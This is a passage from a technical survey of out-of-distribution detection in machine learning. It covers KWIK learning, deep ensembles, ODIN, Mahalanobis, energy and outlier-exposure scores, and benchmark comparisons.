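The hull is usable with few variables, but it can include too much, such as gaps in the training data. Lazebnik (2024), in *Introducing ’Inside’ Out of Distribution*, argues that research on OOD inputs has concentrated on those beyond the edge of the training data and neglected those in gaps within it. His example is a model of men's heights trained on data from Bolivia, where the average is 163.0 cm, and the Netherlands, where it is 183.8 cm. Men from most other countries fall between the two.

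The example is not clear-cut because the heights of the two groups overlap, with standard deviations of 5.5 and 7.1 cm. With samples of equal size, the density between the groups never falls below about 40% of its peak. A height of 173 cm is quite common in the training data. The data lacks men from other countries, but a detector that uses only heights would have trouble detecting this.

Lazebnik's definition works one variable at a time. A value is "inside" OOD if a detector flags it and the training set has both smaller and larger values of that variable. The definition is simple to compute, but being inside in this sense differs from being inside the hull, and the result is sensitive to errors in the training data. If 999 training values lie between 0 and 1 and one is a million, a value of 10 counts as inside. Lazebnik notes this problem and offers a more robust definition, but the experiments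 use the simple one.

He generated artificial datasets with gaps in each variable, computed the quantity to predict from a random formula, and added noise. A program then searched automatically for a good model for each dataset. Errors were larger on average for outside inputs than for inside ones, in datasets with one, two, three and ten variables. In the classification tasks, predictions were worse for inputs that were inside on some variables and outside on others than for inputs that were inside on all variables or outside on all of them.

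This is to be expected when the true relationship is smooth. Suppose the molecules with log P values of 1 and 3 have activities of 5 and 6, and activity can never change by more than 1 for each unit of log P. At 2, the activity must be within 1 of both 5 and 6, so a guess of 5.5 is off by at most 0.5. At 4, the only nearby value is 6, so the activity could be anything from 5 to 7, and the best guess could be off by 1. At 10, it could be off by 7. The possible error inside a gap is limited because the gap has a limited width and known values on both sides, but beyond the edge of the data it keeps growing with distance.

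All of these guarantees depend on the limit on how quickly activity can change. If the limit were 10 per unit instead of 1, the activity at 2 could be anywhere from −4 to 15, so being inside the gap would guarantee little. The descriptors of the training molecules don't determine that limit. The molecules' measured activities can set a minimum for it, but they can't rule out an activity cliff where nobody has tested a molecule.

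## 2008 to 2017: ambiguity as another test of when training data is not enough

In the earlier example, the two molecules had log P values of 1 and 3 and activities of 5 and 6. A new molecule with a log P of 10 is far from both. But if activity must be a linear function of log P, only one line fits the data, and it predicts an activity of 9.5 for the new molecule. If the curve can have any shape, the data don't determine the activity even at a log P of 2, which is between the two known values.

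This suggests a different way to judge an input, which is to check whether the rules that fit the training examples all give the same answer for it. If they give different answers, the training data don't determine the answer, however close the input is to known examples. Distance and density methods use only the locations of the training inputs, while this test also uses their labels.

### "Knows what it knows"

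*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) turned this idea into a formal framework called KWIK. The learner starts with a set $H$ of hypotheses, each a possible rule for turning inputs into outputs. Inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner either answers or outputs ⊥, which means "I don't know". After a ⊥, it receives the correct answer, possibly with noise. A single answer that is off by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ counts as failure, and the probability of failure must be at most $\delta$. The number of ⊥s must also stay within a limit, which rules out a learner that always outputs ⊥.

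When $H$ is finite and the answers contain no noise, the simplest method is enumeration.

1. Keep a list of the hypotheses that fit every answer so far, called the version space.
2. For a new input, compute what each surviving hypothesis predicts.
3. If the predictions are all the same, output that prediction.
4. If they differ, output ⊥, receive the correct answer, and delete every hypothesis that got it wrong.

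Each ⊥ deletes at least one hypothesis, but never the correct one, so there can be at most $|H|-1$ of them. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one customer, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second customer, the peacemaker, is there too. Ten regulars allow 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. The owner therefore needs to say "I don't know" at most 89 times, although 1,024 groups could turn up.

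Noise slows learning because a single surprising observation no longer rules out a hypothesis. By the paper's formula, a learner may have to output ⊥ ("I don't know") about 185 times before it can estimate a biased coin's probability of heads to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

In another example, the cost of each section of a route is a weighted sum of three numbers that describe it, and the weights are unknown. In the training data, [1, 1, 1] has a cost of 3 and [1, 0, 0] has a cost of 1. The first row below is from the paper, and the other two show that distance from the training data matters little.

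| New section | Distance to nearest known section | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 1, 1] | 1 | 2, the difference between the two known costs |
| [1, 1, 0] | 1 | undetermined |
| [10, 0, 0] | 9 | 10, ten times the second known cost |

An ordinary regression could produce weights of 1, 1 and 1, which fit both observations. In the paper's navigation task, a learner using those weights would keep taking a route that costs 13 and never discover that another costs 12.

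These guarantees hold even if an opponent chooses every input, so later inputs don't have to match a training distribution. The guarantees do require the correct rule to be in $H$, an assumption called realizability. If the correct rule is missing, the surviving hypotheses can all agree and be wrong.

A learner that must never be wrong may also have to answer ⊥ very often. In *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum consider the strings of $n$ binary digits, where exactly one string is positive. Until the positive string appears, any unseen string could be positive, so a KWIK learner may need to answer ⊥ $2^n-1$ times, which is more than a million for 20 digits. A learner that always guessed "negative" would make one mistake and then know which string is positive.

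They show that allowing one mistake helps in general. The learner follows the majority of surviving hypotheses when fewer than $\sqrt{|H|}$ of them dissent, and outputs ⊥ otherwise. If the majority is wrong, only the dissenting minority survives, and it is small enough for the learner to finish by enumeration. A refined version of this method outputs ⊥ at most about $\sqrt{2|H|}$ times, so for a million hypotheses the limit on ⊥s drops from 999,999 to about 1,414.

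### The tank classifier

The US Army probably never trained a neural network to recognise tanks only to find that it had learned to recognise the weather, although the story is well known. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions going back to 1992 that contradict each other about the task and about whether the network relied on clouds, shadows or the way the film was developed. It finds no original report and suggests that the story probably grew out of a question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. *Detecting Tanks* quotes the 1992 version, which already calls the story a "legend".

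It is still a useful example. In one version, the photographs show all the Soviet tanks in sunshine and all the US tanks under cloud. We can give each photograph a type score, around −1 for Soviet tanks and 1 for US tanks, and a brightness score, around 1 in sunshine and −1 under cloud. Both scores vary within each group with a standard deviation of 0.2. Two rules then fit all the training data: "US if the type score is above zero" and "US if the brightness score is below zero".

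A US tank in sunshine, at (1, 1), has a familiar type and a familiar brightness. A Soviet tank in extreme glare, at (−1, 5), is brighter than anything in the training set.

| Test | US tank in sunshine | Soviet tank in glare |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | accept | flag |
| Distance to nearest photograph | roughly 2, flag | roughly 4, flag |
| Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean | 7.1, flag | 14.5, flag |
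| Do the two rules disagree? | yes, flag | no, accept |

The bounding box misses the US tank in sunshine because it checks each feature separately. The other two distance tests detect it, but only because the example has so few features. If we add 98 irrelevant features, each with a standard deviation of 1, the typical distance between two photographs of US tanks is about 14. The change in brightness raises this by only about 0.1, so the nearest-neighbour test no longer detects it. The Mahalanobis distance is still unusually large with 100 features, but not with 1,000. Its square is then about 1,048 for the US tank in sunshine, compared with 1,000 ± 45 for ordinary photographs.

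The two rules give different answers for this tank no matter how many irrelevant features there are. But this test works only if $H$ contains both rules. With only the brightness rule, the learner would confidently classify every US tank in sunshine as Soviet. If $H$ instead contained every conceivable rule, the learner would never classify a new photograph, because some of the rules that fit the training data would always give different answers for it.

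### Knowing when to ask a person

Researchers concerned with the safety of advanced AI took up this problem because they wanted systems to consult people before acting on a wrong guess. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, considers a system that learns from labelled examples which outcomes people value. If the examples include happy people but no machines that imitate happiness, the simplest rule might rate both highly. Soares wants the system to notice dimensions on which it has no training data and ask its operators about them.

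The difficulty is choosing which ambiguities to ask about. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether brains matter, the programmers have lost interest. A test for unfamiliar inputs would have the same problem, because an unusual wind pattern is as unfamiliar as a missing brain.

In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues called this problem inductive ambiguity identification in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They saw KWIK as a promising start because a learner considering both tank rules would request a label for a US tank in sunshine, though efficient algorithms existed only for simple sets of hypotheses. One variant relaxes realizability, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for linear rules. Most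 other methods that request labels assume that later inputs come from the training distribution. That assumption fails if, for example, the Soviets learn about the classifier and disguise their tanks.

Taylor proposed a weaker assumption than realizability in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 EA Global talk that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published. The system starts with a probability $Q(f)$, possibly wrong, for each possible rule $f$. The assumption is that for some fixed number $k$, every $Q(f)$ is at least $P(f)/k$, where $P(f)$ is the probability an ideal prior would give the rule. Early results suggested that a learner could then avoid disasters in some settings.

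Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wanted a system that often performs well on a new distribution and recognises when it is performing badly. They had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings fail on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. One common remedy assumes covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not, and gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new inputs. Amodei and colleagues object that nobody can test this assumption without labels from the new distribution, so a system that relies on it could fail silently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly notes that the correct labels can change while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Disagreement between old hypotheses would not reveal this change either.

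They also point out that detection doesn't determine what a system should do next. The system may be able to ask a person for help, but it can be unclear what to ask when the output is complicated, and there may be no time if it must act immediately.

### Deep ensembles

A neural network can represent far too many rules to list. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, usually train five networks instead. All use the same design and training data, but each starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their class probabilities.

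A common measure of disagreement is the mutual information. If $p_m$ is the prediction of network $m$, and $H$ now stands for entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 bit for even odds between two classes, it is

$$\text{MI} = H\!\left(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M p_m\right)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M H(p_m)$$

Suppose one network gives a 99% chance that the tank in sunshine is American and another gives 1%. The average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, and the mutual information is 0.92 bits. If both networks give 50%, the average is the same but the mutual information is zero. The first case resembles having two hypotheses that fit the training data but predict different labels for this photograph, while the second could result from a blurred photograph.

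Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble of networks on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. The entropy of its average prediction was higher on letters than on digits, and adding networks increased it. Another method, which randomly switches off parts of a single network, still made confident predictions for some letters. But the networks in the ensemble agreed most on the letter I because it looks like a 1, even though any digit they predicted would be wrong.

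Five networks are also a tiny sample of the rules that fit the training data, and they come from the same training procedure. If brightness is easier to learn than tank type, all five may learn brightness. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), about networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated networks have low uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong.

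Tests on images support averaging across networks more clearly than measuring disagreement between them. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) trained five networks on 200 classes of photographs and tested them on nine collections of out-of-distribution images.

| Score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 0.860 |
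| Mutual information of the ensemble | 0.835 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 0.882 |
| Average of the five entropies | 0.881 |

Foreign images tended to make every network's predictions uncertain, and predictions that are all uncertain can't differ strongly. Mutual information did best on only one collection, whose images were chosen because a trained network misclassified them with high confidence. Xia and Bouganis think averaging helps because the networks miss different foreign images and so compensate for each other's errors.

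The result depends on the data and the alternatives compared. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that mutual information was the best of three related measures for models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but cautioned that the ranking can change with the kind of shift. In *probly* (2026), ensembles clearly beat a single network at detecting foreign images, but their advantage was less clear in deciding which predictions to withhold.

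Even a good ensemble can become unreliable on altered inputs. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model* (2026), a deep ensemble did better than three other methods on CIFAR-10. But when the images were heavily corrupted, its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 57.5%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.7 to 20.6 percentage points.

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing* (2025) provides the best evidence that disagreement indicates error, because it compared the two directly. It applied ensembles of networks to simulations of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. As climate change shifted the simulated sea temperatures and winds, disagreement among the networks reliably indicated the growth in error, while their estimates of uncertainty from noise in the data became less reliable.

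### Rules that differ only outside the training range

More data of the same kind may not resolve an ambiguity. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares the sine function with a polynomial of degree 9 that differs from it by at most about 0.007 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. At $3\pi$, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

They prove a limit on how well any test can tell two such rules apart. Let $\varepsilon_W$ be the root-mean-square difference between the rules over the training range, $n$ the number of observations, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. For at least one of the two rules, the probability of identifying it correctly is at most

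$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\varepsilon_W}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. For the sine and the polynomial, with inputs spread evenly over the range, $\varepsilon_W$ is about 0.0015. If the noise is 0.1, a hundred observations give at most a 53% chance, and ten thousand give at most 77%. With a million, the limit is so close to 100% that it no longer matters. But if two rules agree exactly within the range, $\varepsilon_W$ is zero and the limit stays at 50% however much data there is. Zhao's argument about inputs that never occur in training leads to the same conclusion.

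The modeller's assumptions can then matter more than the fit. A network trained on $x$ alone had an error of 0.3% within the training range and 156% between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. The same network, given $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs, had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. Those inputs build in the assumption that the pattern repeats. The first network's training error did not reveal that it lacked this assumption.

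Labels from just outside the training range can help resolve ambiguity in the training data. Aguilar and colleagues ran 300 trials in which a program had to choose between repeating functions, two kinds of polynomial and the raw input. Using cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing, the program chose the repeating functions in 81.3% of trials. When it was tested on points just beyond the training range instead, it chose the repeating functions every time.

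They found a similar effect in slides of lymph-node tissue. A network trained on slides from three hospitals distinguished tumours from normal tissue with an AUROC of 0.998 at those hospitals, but only 0.754 at another hospital that stained its slides differently. Converting every image to a common stain, based on how dyes absorb light, raised the AUROC at the new hospital to 0.984 without using any of its data. Changing the colours randomly, with a transformation of the same mathematical form, lowered it to 0.631.

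## 2016 to 2022: scores taken from trained classifiers

Training five networks to see whether they disagree takes a lot of computation, and most people who use a large image classifier have only one network, which somebody else trained. In 2016 researchers began looking for outlier scores that they could compute from a single trained classifier.

Researchers took scores from trained classifiers because older outlier detection methods work badly on raw images. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and moving the picture one pixel to the left can change nearly all of them without changing what it shows. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) point out in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* that density estimates, nearest neighbours and clustering are unreliable on data with so many dimensions.

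A trained classifier has already simplified the image. Its layers turn the pixels into features, an internal representation of perhaps 500 to 2,000 numbers, and its last layer turns the features into logits, one raw score for each class. The softmax function converts the logits $f_1,\dots,f_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^K e^{f_j}}$$

The last layer can separate the classes only by the images' features, so training gives images of the same class similar features, however different their pixels are. Li and colleagues stress the drawback that the features may leave out anything that did not help separate the training classes.

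### Train on one dataset, detect another

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability, $\max_i p_i$. This is the probability the classifier assigns to its predicted class, and the detector flags inputs for which it is low.

Bishop's argument about inputs far from every class suggests that detecting outliers by their top softmax probability should fail, and Hendrycks and Gimpel agreed that softmax probabilities are poor measures of confidence. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. But it usually gave real digits a higher one. Detection depends only on this ranking, and the AUROC for distinguishing digits from noise was 0.90.

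They tested how well the score could pick out a network's wrong predictions and, separately, inputs from another distribution. For the second test, they trained a network on one public dataset and mixed that dataset's test examples with examples from a different one. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and notes that earlier work on deep classifiers often used low-quality or proprietary data. With two public datasets, anyone could repeat the experiment, and nobody had to label the outliers. This became the standard test, and in practice "out-of-distribution" came to mean "from another dataset".

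| Training data | AUROC for its own errors | Foreign data | AUROC for foreign data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.97 | Printed letters | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs in 10 classes | 0.93 | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 0.87 | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 |
| News text, labelled by part of speech | 0.96 | Blog posts | 0.61 |

The score was excellent at finding the news tagger's mistakes but only slightly better than chance at recognising blog posts, which Hendrycks and Gimpel describe as unusually close to the training text.

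### ODIN's temperature and perturbation

Liang and colleagues' detector, ODIN, makes two changes to this score. The first is to divide every logit by a number $T$, called the temperature, before applying the softmax:

$$S(x;T) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

At $T=1$, the score depends mostly on the classes whose logits are closest to the top logit. At a very high temperature, all the probabilities are nearly equal, and the small differences that remain depend on the average gap between the top logit and the others.

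Suppose a photograph of a dog has logits of 6 for dog, 4 for cat and 0 for truck, and a foreign image has 6, 3.3 and 3.3. At $T=1$ the dog scores 0.879 and the foreign image 0.882, so the foreign image looks slightly more familiar. At $T=1000$ the scores are 0.3342 and 0.3339. The order reverses because the average gap between the top logit and the others is 4 for the dog and 2.7 for the foreign image. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in real images. A dog looks somewhat like a cat and nothing like a truck, while the losing classes tend to have similar logits for a foreign image.

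The second change moves every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score:

$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

The logarithm of the score then rises by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. When an ID image and a foreign image had the same score, the ID image usually had the larger gradient, so its score rose more.

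Liang and colleagues counted ID inputs as positives, as most later papers did, so their FPR@95 is the share of foreign images that a detector wrongly accepts. ODIN cut this share from 34.7% to 4.3% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on foreign images cropped from Tiny ImageNet, another photograph collection. It helped much less when the foreign images came from the same collection as the training data. For a network trained on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes, with images from the other 20 as the foreign ones, the share fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

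Liang and colleagues also chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ separately for each foreign dataset, using 1,000 of its images. In practice, nobody would have such images for outliers not yet seen. A later version, *Generalized ODIN* (2020), sets $\varepsilon$ without any foreign images.

### Distance from the nearest class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to a network's features. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of $x$, $\mu_c$ the average features of the training images in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ one covariance matrix shared by all the classes. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

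$$M(x) = \min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

Their reasoning starts from the fact that the log-odds are a linear function of the input whenever the classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, as in Bishop's two-class example, where the log-odds were $4x-8$. The last layer of a classifier also computes log-odds as a linear function of the features, so the features might follow normal distributions with a shared covariance. That is only a guess, because other distributions give linear log-odds too. If it is right, the distance measures how far the input is from even the nearest class, which the softmax leaves out.

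The results show how much each part contributed for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the foreign data. The threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution (ID) images.

| Score | Foreign images detected |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 32.5% |
| ODIN | 86.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance, final features only | 54.5% |
| The same, with a perturbation like ODIN's | 92.3% |
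| The same, combining features from several layers | 96.4% |

By itself the distance was far behind ODIN. The two additions put it ahead, but both had settings to tune. Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 ID and 1,000 foreign images, and also ran a stricter test that replaced the foreign images used for tuning with ID images altered to fool the network. In the worst case, a network trained on CIFAR-100 with house numbers as the foreign data, the Mahalanobis detector's success rate fell from 91.9% to 41.9%, and ODIN's fell from 62.7% to 12.2%. The maximum softmax probability, which has no settings, scored 20.3%, so ODIN's advantage over it in this case came entirely from tuning on house numbers.

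### The energy score

The softmax throws away the overall size of the logits. Logits of (2, 1, 0) and (10, 9, 8) both give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, because adding 8 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps this information:

$$E(x) = -\log\sum_{j=1}^K e^{f_j(x)}$$

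The energies of the two inputs are about −2.4 and −10.4. Lower energy is supposed to mean a more familiar input, so the second passes more easily.

The two scores are related by $\log \max_i p_i = E(x) + \max_i f_i(x)$. For the two inputs, the right-hand side is −2.4 + 2 and −10.4 + 10, which both equal −0.4. Liu and colleagues observe that ID images tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit, so adding the two cancels part of the difference between ID and OOD images. In one example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number have top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

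A network trained on CIFAR-10 accepted an average of 51% of foreign images when scored by maximum softmax probability and 33% when scored by energy. The average AUROC improved much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six foreign datasets.

Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is aligned with the density of the inputs, which is doubtful. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so a network could add 8 to every logit for some images, and their energies would change greatly while the loss stayed the same. Ordinary training therefore doesn't force energy to track how common an input is, and the score may work well on one network and badly on another.

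### Nearest neighbours among the features

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) returned to the score that Ramaswamy and colleagues had used in 2000, the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, and applied it to features. It first divides each feature vector by its length, $z = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$, so that only the direction matters. The method does not assume that the features are normally distributed, but it has to store and search the training features.

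The inputs with logits (2, 1, 0) and (10, 9, 8) show how differently these scores can behave. The logits alone do not determine the two feature-based scores, so suppose that the features are the three logits. Suppose also that the nearest class centre to both inputs is (4, 1, 0), that the class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that the $k$-th nearest training image to both inputs is also at (4, 1, 0).

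| Score | (2, 1, 0) | (10, 9, 8) | More familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.67 | 0.67 | neither |
| ODIN at T = 1000, without the perturbation | 0.3337 | 0.3337 | neither |
| Energy | −2.4 | −10.4 | (10, 9, 8) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2 | 12.8 | (2, 1, 0) |
| k-th neighbour distance, after scaling to length 1 | 0.22 | 0.69 | (2, 1, 0) |

ODIN's perturbation could break the tie, but it depends on gradients, which can't be computed from the logits alone. Energy and the Mahalanobis distance disagree because an energy detector flags only values that are too high. An energy of −10.4 is far from the class centre's −4.1, but it is lower, so the detector doesn't flag it.

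### Outlier exposure

None of these scores changes the classifier. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained it to be unsure about a large collection of unrelated images, in the hope that it would also be unsure about foreign images of other kinds. Their loss has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K\log p_i(x')\Big]$$

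The first part is the usual loss on the training set $D_{\text{in}}$. The second applies to the auxiliary outliers $D_{\text{aux}}$ and is smallest when the classifier assigns equal probability to all $K$ classes. With three classes, the minimum is 1.10. Probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 give a loss of 1.41, and a confident prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 gives 3.08. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5 for images.

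For the CIFAR-10 classifier, Hendrycks and colleagues took the auxiliary outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web, after removing every CIFAR image. They took the foreign test images from other datasets and counted them as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID images that a detector wrongly flags. Outlier exposure reduced it from 34.9% to 9.5%. A house-number classifier whose auxiliary outliers were all natural photographs could also detect emojis and letters. But the auxiliary images had to be varied. When they used images distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything new.

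Liu and colleagues built a similar method around energy. They added a penalty when a training image $x$ has an energy above a limit $m_{\text{in}}$ or an auxiliary image $x'$ has one below a limit $m_{\text{out}}$:

$$\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2 + \max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2$$

This training links energy to how familiar an input is, which ordinary training does not guarantee. In tests with CIFAR-10, the resulting detector accepted an average of 3.3% of out-of-distribution images, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure.

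Both methods depend on how well the auxiliary images represent outliers that arrive later, so current tests try to avoid overlap between the two. *AOE* (2026), which compares several methods derived from outlier exposure, trains its CIFAR classifiers with auxiliary images that share no categories with the CIFAR classes or the outlier test sets.

### How the scores rank today

Researchers now usually compare detectors on OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark that specifies the training datasets and the foreign datasets paired with each. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) ran twelve detectors on it, including their own, the Vendi Novelty Score (VNS). The column for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, averages results from three networks of different designs.

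| Detector | Year | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUROC | ImageNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 2016 | 0.898 | 0.786 | 0.817 |
| k-th neighbour in feature space | 2022 | 0.922 | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 2025 | 0.914 | 0.816 | 0.868 |
| VNS | 2026 | 0.931 | 0.823 | 0.885 |

Ten years of work have raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07, a modest gain compared with the early claims. The ImageNet average also combines very different results. VNS reaches 0.967 on nature photographs from the iNaturalist website but only 0.752 on SSB-Hard, one of the two out-of-distribution datasets that OpenOOD classes as close to ImageNet. The maximum softmax probability scores 0.888 on iNaturalist and 0.709 on SSB-Hard.

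Pasarkar and Dieng did not include the plain energy score or the original Mahalanobis distance. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested both on 44 public ImageNet networks, using five foreign datasets from OpenOOD.

| Score | Average share of foreign images accepted |
|---|---|
| Energy | 53.0% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% |
| k-th neighbour in feature space | 48.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% |
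| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% |

The energy score's early advantage disappears in this comparison. The share of inputs it accepted ranged from 22.6% on one network to 95.9% on another. Such instability is to be expected, because the training loss does not constrain the score.

### Why Mahalanobis++ rescales the features

The Mahalanobis distance was also inconsistent. Two networks of similar accuracy could give very different results, and on some the distance failed to flag even single-colour images. Müller and Hein traced this to the lengths of the feature vectors, which varied much more than they would if every class followed a normal distribution with the same covariance.

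An image can look familiar simply because its feature vector is short. If a class has 1,024 normally distributed features, the squared Mahalanobis distance of its images from the class centre averages 1,024. Suppose the centre is 20 units from zero by the same measure. A blank image whose features are close to zero then has a squared distance of only about 400, so it looks more typical than most of the training images.

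Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the class means and the covariance, and does the same to each new input's feature vector. On the SwinV2-B network, this cut the average share of foreign images accepted from 41.6% to 26.7%. The original distance failed 10 of 17 tests with simple artificial images on a SwinV2 network, while the new version passed all 17. Rescaling improved the results on 41 of the 44 networks. In two of the three exceptions, feature lengths already varied about as much as the normal model predicts, so rescaling had nothing to correct. The relative version in Pasarkar and Dieng's comparison also subtracts the input's distance to the centre of all the training data, to discount features that are unusual for every class.

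### Newer scores and borrowed knowledge

VNS adds an input's rescaled features to those of a training class and measures how much more varied the class becomes. It does this for the most probable classes and weights each result by that class's probability, so it combines features with logits. It is fast because it keeps only the main direction of each class's features. On the ResNet-50 network it took 0.8 milliseconds per image, including the classifier's own work, while relative Mahalanobis++ took 65. It worked as well with 1% of the training images as with all of them.

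Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, introduced another score, VarRatio, which has no settings at all. If $d_c$ is the squared distance to class $c$ after the rescaling that Mahalanobis++ uses, the score is

$$\log \min_c d_c - \log \operatorname{Var}_c(d_c)$$

An input about equally far from every class has a small variance and therefore a high score. VarRatio beat Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks, with an average AUROC of 0.891 on ImageNet and 0.808 on CIFAR-100. These figures come from different networks than Pasarkar and Dieng's, so we can't tell from them which of the two scores is better.

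Lee and Kang needed a score without settings to measure how much detectors such as ODIN and the 2018 Mahalanobis detector gain from using foreign images in advance. They fitted a linear rule to separate the features of ID and foreign images. On CIFAR-100, the rule reached an AUROC of 0.945 on unseen images from the same foreign dataset. When they fitted it on the other foreign datasets instead, the AUROC fell to 0.747, well below VarRatio, because the rule had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset, as OpenOOD allows, did not cause this problem.

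Even without this problem, the best score depends on the network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks with the same design but different training recipes, and no detector was best for all of them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that the best detectors also changed with how far the foreign images were from the training classes. They could predict a useful shortlist of detectors from how tightly a network's features cluster by class, without using any foreign images. But simple scores based on class probabilities were best at finding the network's own mistakes on both network designs they studied.

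## 2018 to 2025: density models that prefer foreign data

A score from a classifier can miss anything the classifier doesn't use. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, imagine a classifier that solves its task perfectly using only the first pixel. It would be confident about any image with a normal first pixel. A model of the density $p(x)$ has to account for the whole image, and it needs no labels. Bishop had proposed a density threshold in 1994, but his estimation method was impractical for images of 3,072 numbers. By 2018, neural networks could model such images well enough to generate convincing new ones.

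Researchers tried three kinds of density model. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, which gives an approximate density. A normalising flow, such as Glow, reversibly transforms the image $x$ into a point $f(x)$ that should follow a standard normal distribution. A flow gives an exact density:

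$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

Here $p_Z$ is the standard normal density, and the second term, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches or shrinks space around $x$. For the blood test, we can use $f(x) = (x-100)/10$. At a reading of 100, the standard normal density is 0.399 and $f$ shrinks distances tenfold, so the model's density there is 0.0399.

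### House numbers beat the training photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They also trained Glow on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, and tested it on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

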